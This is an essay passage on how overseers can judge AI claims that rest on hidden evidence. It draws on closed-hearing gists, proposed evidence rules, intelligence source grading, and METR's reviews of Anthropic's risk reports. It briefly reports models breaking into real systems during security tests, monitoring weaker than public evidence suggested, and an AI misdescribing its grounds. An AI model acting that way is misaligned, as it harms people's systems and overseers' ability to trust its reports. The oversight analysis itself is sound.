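The inspector could ask instead for a detail that appears only in the files and that a measurement can confirm, such as the diameter of a bolt hole that the maker enlarged during a repair. Suppose the AI calls 95% of safe brackets safe. It also approves 5% of unsafe brackets if it has read the file, but 95% if it has not, because it then says "safe" almost automatically. If the inspector thinks there is a 60% chance that it read the file, it approves unsafe brackets

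0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 41%

of the time, and the likelihood ratio of its "safe" is about 2.3. Now suppose it gives the right diameter, which it would do 95% of the time if it had read the file and 5% of the time if it were guessing. The chance that it read the file rises to about 97%, and the likelihood ratio of "safe" rises to about 12. An inspector who started at 80% would move to 98% instead of 90%. The diameter is no evidence about the bracket's strength. It helps because it makes it more likely that the AI's good record applies to this answer.

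### A lawyer who can see the file

A suspect can contest a warrant later, usually with access to much of the evidence. In some British cases, however, the government wants to keep its evidence from the other party permanently. After the European Court of Human Rights criticised Britain's handling of national security deportations in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), Parliament created a tribunal that can hear secret evidence in closed session. The person concerned and their own lawyers have to leave, but a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate stays to argue on the person's behalf.

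Once special advocates have read the secret material, they may not discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. A man whom a secret report places at a meeting in Leeds on 4 March, for example, may have a hospital record showing that he was elsewhere, but nobody can tell him which day to account for. Special advocates have also complained that in practice they can rarely call their own evidence. Lord Kerr warned in *Al Rawi v. Security Service* (2011) that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead."

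British courts dealt with part of the problem by requiring a gist, a summary of the case that leaves out the secret sources. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned orders restricting the movements of terrorism suspects, the House of Lords followed a European ruling from earlier that year and held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the special advocate. The hearing is unfair if the government discloses only general assertions and its case rests decisively on secret material, however strong that material is. The rule doesn't apply everywhere. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance claimed discrimination, and the Supreme Court allowed the government to defend the claim without giving him a gist.

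For the bracket, a cleared engineer could act as the special advocate, read the maker's files and argue that the part should not fly. This resembles debate between two AIs that have both seen the evidence, except that the engineer has a professional duty of secrecy. The inspector would get a gist, such as "the files record one crack, at the upper bolt hole, which the maker judged harmless in 2024", and could then examine that hole. A gist such as "the files show no significant defect" would be inadequate because it gives the inspector nothing to check.

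The employee whose medical records an AI has assessed needs a gist even more. If the AI finds him unfit to work at heights because of a seizure in 2019, he may be the only person who knows that the seizure was his brother's and that a clerk misfiled the note. Someone with access to the records has to check the gist against them, because an AI can misdescribe its grounds. When the grounds are patterns in the model's weights, nobody can yet check the gist reliably, and one written by the AI may be plausible without being accurate.

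### Machine evidence without a witness

In a closed hearing, the special advocate can usually question a witness about the secret evidence. A party that offers an AI's output in court might call no witness. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party calling an expert witness to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A party could try to avoid these requirements by submitting a program's conclusion as an exhibit.

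Proposed Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, would close that gap. It would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a person. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements (a) to (d). The draft exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments". The federal judiciary published it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the published timetable it could take effect on December 1, 2027 at the earliest.

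The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft, arguing that Rule 702 is already sufficient. Other critics worry that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert might encourage lawyers not to call one, and a program can't be cross-examined. The draft also doesn't define "simple instrument". A thermometer surely qualifies, but it's less clear whether a breath-alcohol analyser that runs on proprietary code does. The draft covers only evidence that a party admits came from a machine, so it doesn't address forged recordings. It also gives the opposing party no new right to see a vendor's code or data, and the lack of such access was the obstacle for defendants who wanted to examine COMPAS.

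Requirements (b) and (d) would be the hardest to meet with hidden evidence. A court can't easily decide whether an AI had sufficient data if nobody may open the files. A low average error rate wouldn't be enough either. No5, a barristers' chambers in England, argues that low error rates across many outputs do not show that a particular output is sound, and that adding stages, agents and citations to a workflow doesn't solve the problem if each stage depends on an uninspected step before it. That goes too far as an account of evidence, because an error rate does change the odds for a single case. But requirement (d) reflects the same concern. A court wants to know that the method worked in the case before it, partly because the losing party is entitled to a reason.

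### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence officers can't exclude weak evidence as a court can, so they label it. British naval intelligence introduced the Admiralty code around the start of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use some form of it. The code rates the source of every report with a letter and the content with a number.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
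|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A dependable agent whose report contradicts everything else known gets a B5, while an unknown caller whose story matches satellite photographs gets an F1. On this scale, a well-tested AI that describes files nobody else can open earns a B6 at best. The 6 is useful because an overseer who wrote down only "usually reliable" might forget that nothing else supports the claim. Agreement from eight more models should not change the 6 to a 1 if they all learned from the same textbooks or read the same file.

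People interpret the grades differently. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked US Army officers to convert them into probabilities, and the answers varied widely. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, ran two experiments in which 25 and 27 professional analysts judged how likely a report was to be accurate from its grades alone. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier judgments of the same grades. The samples are small, but the finding is a problem for the code because separate grades should be most useful when they conflict.

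Mandel and colleagues also varied whether a report was classified, which made no significant difference to the analysts. The public may be less careful, since Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people gave the same information more weight when they thought it had been secret. An AI's reference to confidential files could therefore impress an inexperienced overseer when it should make them cautious.

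Intelligence Community Directive 206 (2007, revised 2015) requires American intelligence analysts to cite the sources behind their reports. They can keep a source's identity secret, but they must describe what affects the quality of each important source, including its access to the information, possible bias, age and the risk of deliberate deception. A summary then sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and notes which sources matter most to the conclusions.

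The need for such rules was obvious after the invasion of Iraq. American analysts had relied on a defector code-named Curveball for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the analysts could not question him. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made the story up. A US agency had already identified another supporting source as a fabricator, but the warning had not reached the analysts who used his reports.

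A description of this kind would suit an AI better than a letter. For the bracket, it might read: "The maker supplied the model. It approves 95% of safe aluminium brackets and 40% of unsafe ones, and it has not been tested on titanium. Receipts show that it opened 180 of 240 files. Nobody else has read them." The inspector can calculate a likelihood ratio from the two approval rates and see from the other details why that ratio may not apply.

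### What a reviewer's word adds

An overseer who can't open a file can sometimes send in a third party who can. The reviewer's approval then becomes one more report to weigh. Suppose the original claim is false. The reviewer will expose it only if the material they see contains the fault, they are competent enough to notice it, they are independent enough to object, and they are free to get the objection to the overseer in recognisable form. If each step has some chance of succeeding given the ones before it, and the reviewer approves every true claim, then

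likelihood ratio of an approval = 1 / (1 − access × competence × independence × freedom)

The figures below are invented, but they show how the four depend on one another.

| Reviewer | Chance of exposing a false claim | Likelihood ratio of approval | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on all four | 96% | 25 | 99% |
| 90% on all four | 66% | 2.9 | 92% |
| 90%, but only 50% on freedom | 36% | 1.6 | 86% |
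| 90%, but only 20% on access | 15% | 1.2 | 82% |
| Perfect, but 0% on freedom | 0% | 1 | 80% |

A reviewer who is only good on all four adds less than one might expect, and even an excellent reviewer adds nothing if no one outside the review hears their objections.

The table assumes that a suppressed objection still looks like approval to the overseer, for example because the company softened the wording. If the company instead blocks the whole review, the effect depends on whether people knew about it. When a review that everyone knows is under way never appears, its absence is evidence against the claim. But if nobody knows, a company can hire three reviewers and release whichever report it likes. Suppose each reviewer would catch a false claim 73% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the three would then approve a false claim with probability 1 − 0.73³, or about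 61%, and the likelihood ratio of the published approval falls from 3.7 to 1.6. Companies should therefore have to announce reviews before they begin.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence about its own models under two arrangements in autumn 2026. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

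Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report could not have discovered this.

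The other arrangement gave METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, saying that it could not publish everything relevant to safety. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that six METR staff got nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work as the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

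METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index but fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

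*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2.

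That line mattered because it was connected to a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had disagreed in public before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Published disagreements like these are the best available evidence that METR's agreement is informative, because a reviewer that has approved every claim might have seen only sound claims or might be unable to object.

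Anthropic could still redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures work somewhat like a gist. Readers learn roughly what is missing, which is better than undisclosed redactions, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it. This matters because METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another competent reader might have chosen a different one.

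A British parliamentary committee has also asked to read the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11 and pointing out that a reason not to publish the report does not justify refusing to share it confidentially. British closed hearings rest on the same distinction. The committee would need technical advisers to get much from the report, but its existence does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

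METR depends on that goodwill for its access, and critics also doubt its independence. It took no payment for the acceleration study, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

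The objection about ties is a stronger reason to doubt METR when it agrees with a company than when it disagrees. The ties give METR a motive to go easy on the company, so they make it more credible when it reports that the company's monitoring is weaker than it looks. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. An aircraft maker can't refuse to have a part inspected and keep selling it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of people who supervise AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. METR has a good deal of knowledge and observation, and it can publish what it finds, but it cannot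 stop a release.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant compares a company's books with agreed rules, but even a specialist reviewing these risks has to exercise judgement. Readers who can't see the evidence must either trust that judgement or fall back on Goldman's criteria, such as the reviewer's interests and track record.

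Preparing for an inspection can also expose errors before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while staff were assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer, they noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, so the earlier count was wrong, though as far as anyone can tell it was honest. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

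### Weaknesses that nobody will describe

The public had even less evidence for judging a claim made on December 5, 2026. That day, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

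Anthropic had been much more open about an earlier set of results. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack endangered any system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that outsiders can check the HAWK attack more easily. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtle speed-up of an attack that remains impractical, so experts have to study the argument. Even a computer-checked proof needs someone to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

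The same difference determines whether the companies could prove they have an attack without revealing it. If the December weaknesses allow a practical attack, a government agency could make a fresh key, give the companies only the public half, and ask for the secret half back. If they returned it, that would be overwhelming evidence that the attack works, and the agency would learn nothing about the method, as with the two alloys in a zero-knowledge proof. If the weaknesses only slightly reduce the work and the attack remains infeasible, no such demonstration is possible, and someone has to read the mathematics.

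Some people outside the companies evidently know more than the public does. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. The government has since issued warnings about the weaknesses, but these add a second check of the claim only if its mathematicians worked through the attack themselves. If they relied on the companies' account, the government has only endorsed it, as when a second AI approves the first one's summary of a test report without seeing the report. A confirmation from an allied government would raise the same question, since its experts might have seen the attack itself or only an American briefing.

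The official warnings also conflicted. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that rattled markets. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US notices from December 2. In one, three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. But without knowing the algorithm or the resources an attack would require, readers can't tell whether the agencies disagreed about the facts or described the same facts differently.

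The companies' conduct is also evidence. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Moving sooner is expensive and disruptive, and a company that had invented or exaggerated the finding would have less reason to do it. Separate findings from two laboratories are also stronger evidence than a finding from one, although the laboratories have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and both benefit if people believe their models are powerful.

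How much of this an overseer needs depends on the decision. A bank deciding when to replace its encryption will have to do it eventually, so if the claim turned out to be exaggerated, the bank would only have spent the money early. Even without an explanation, the companies' report and the official warnings are probably enough to justify moving sooner. Someone deciding whether to sell bitcoin needs to know whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which secure its transactions, and the joint statement leaves that open.
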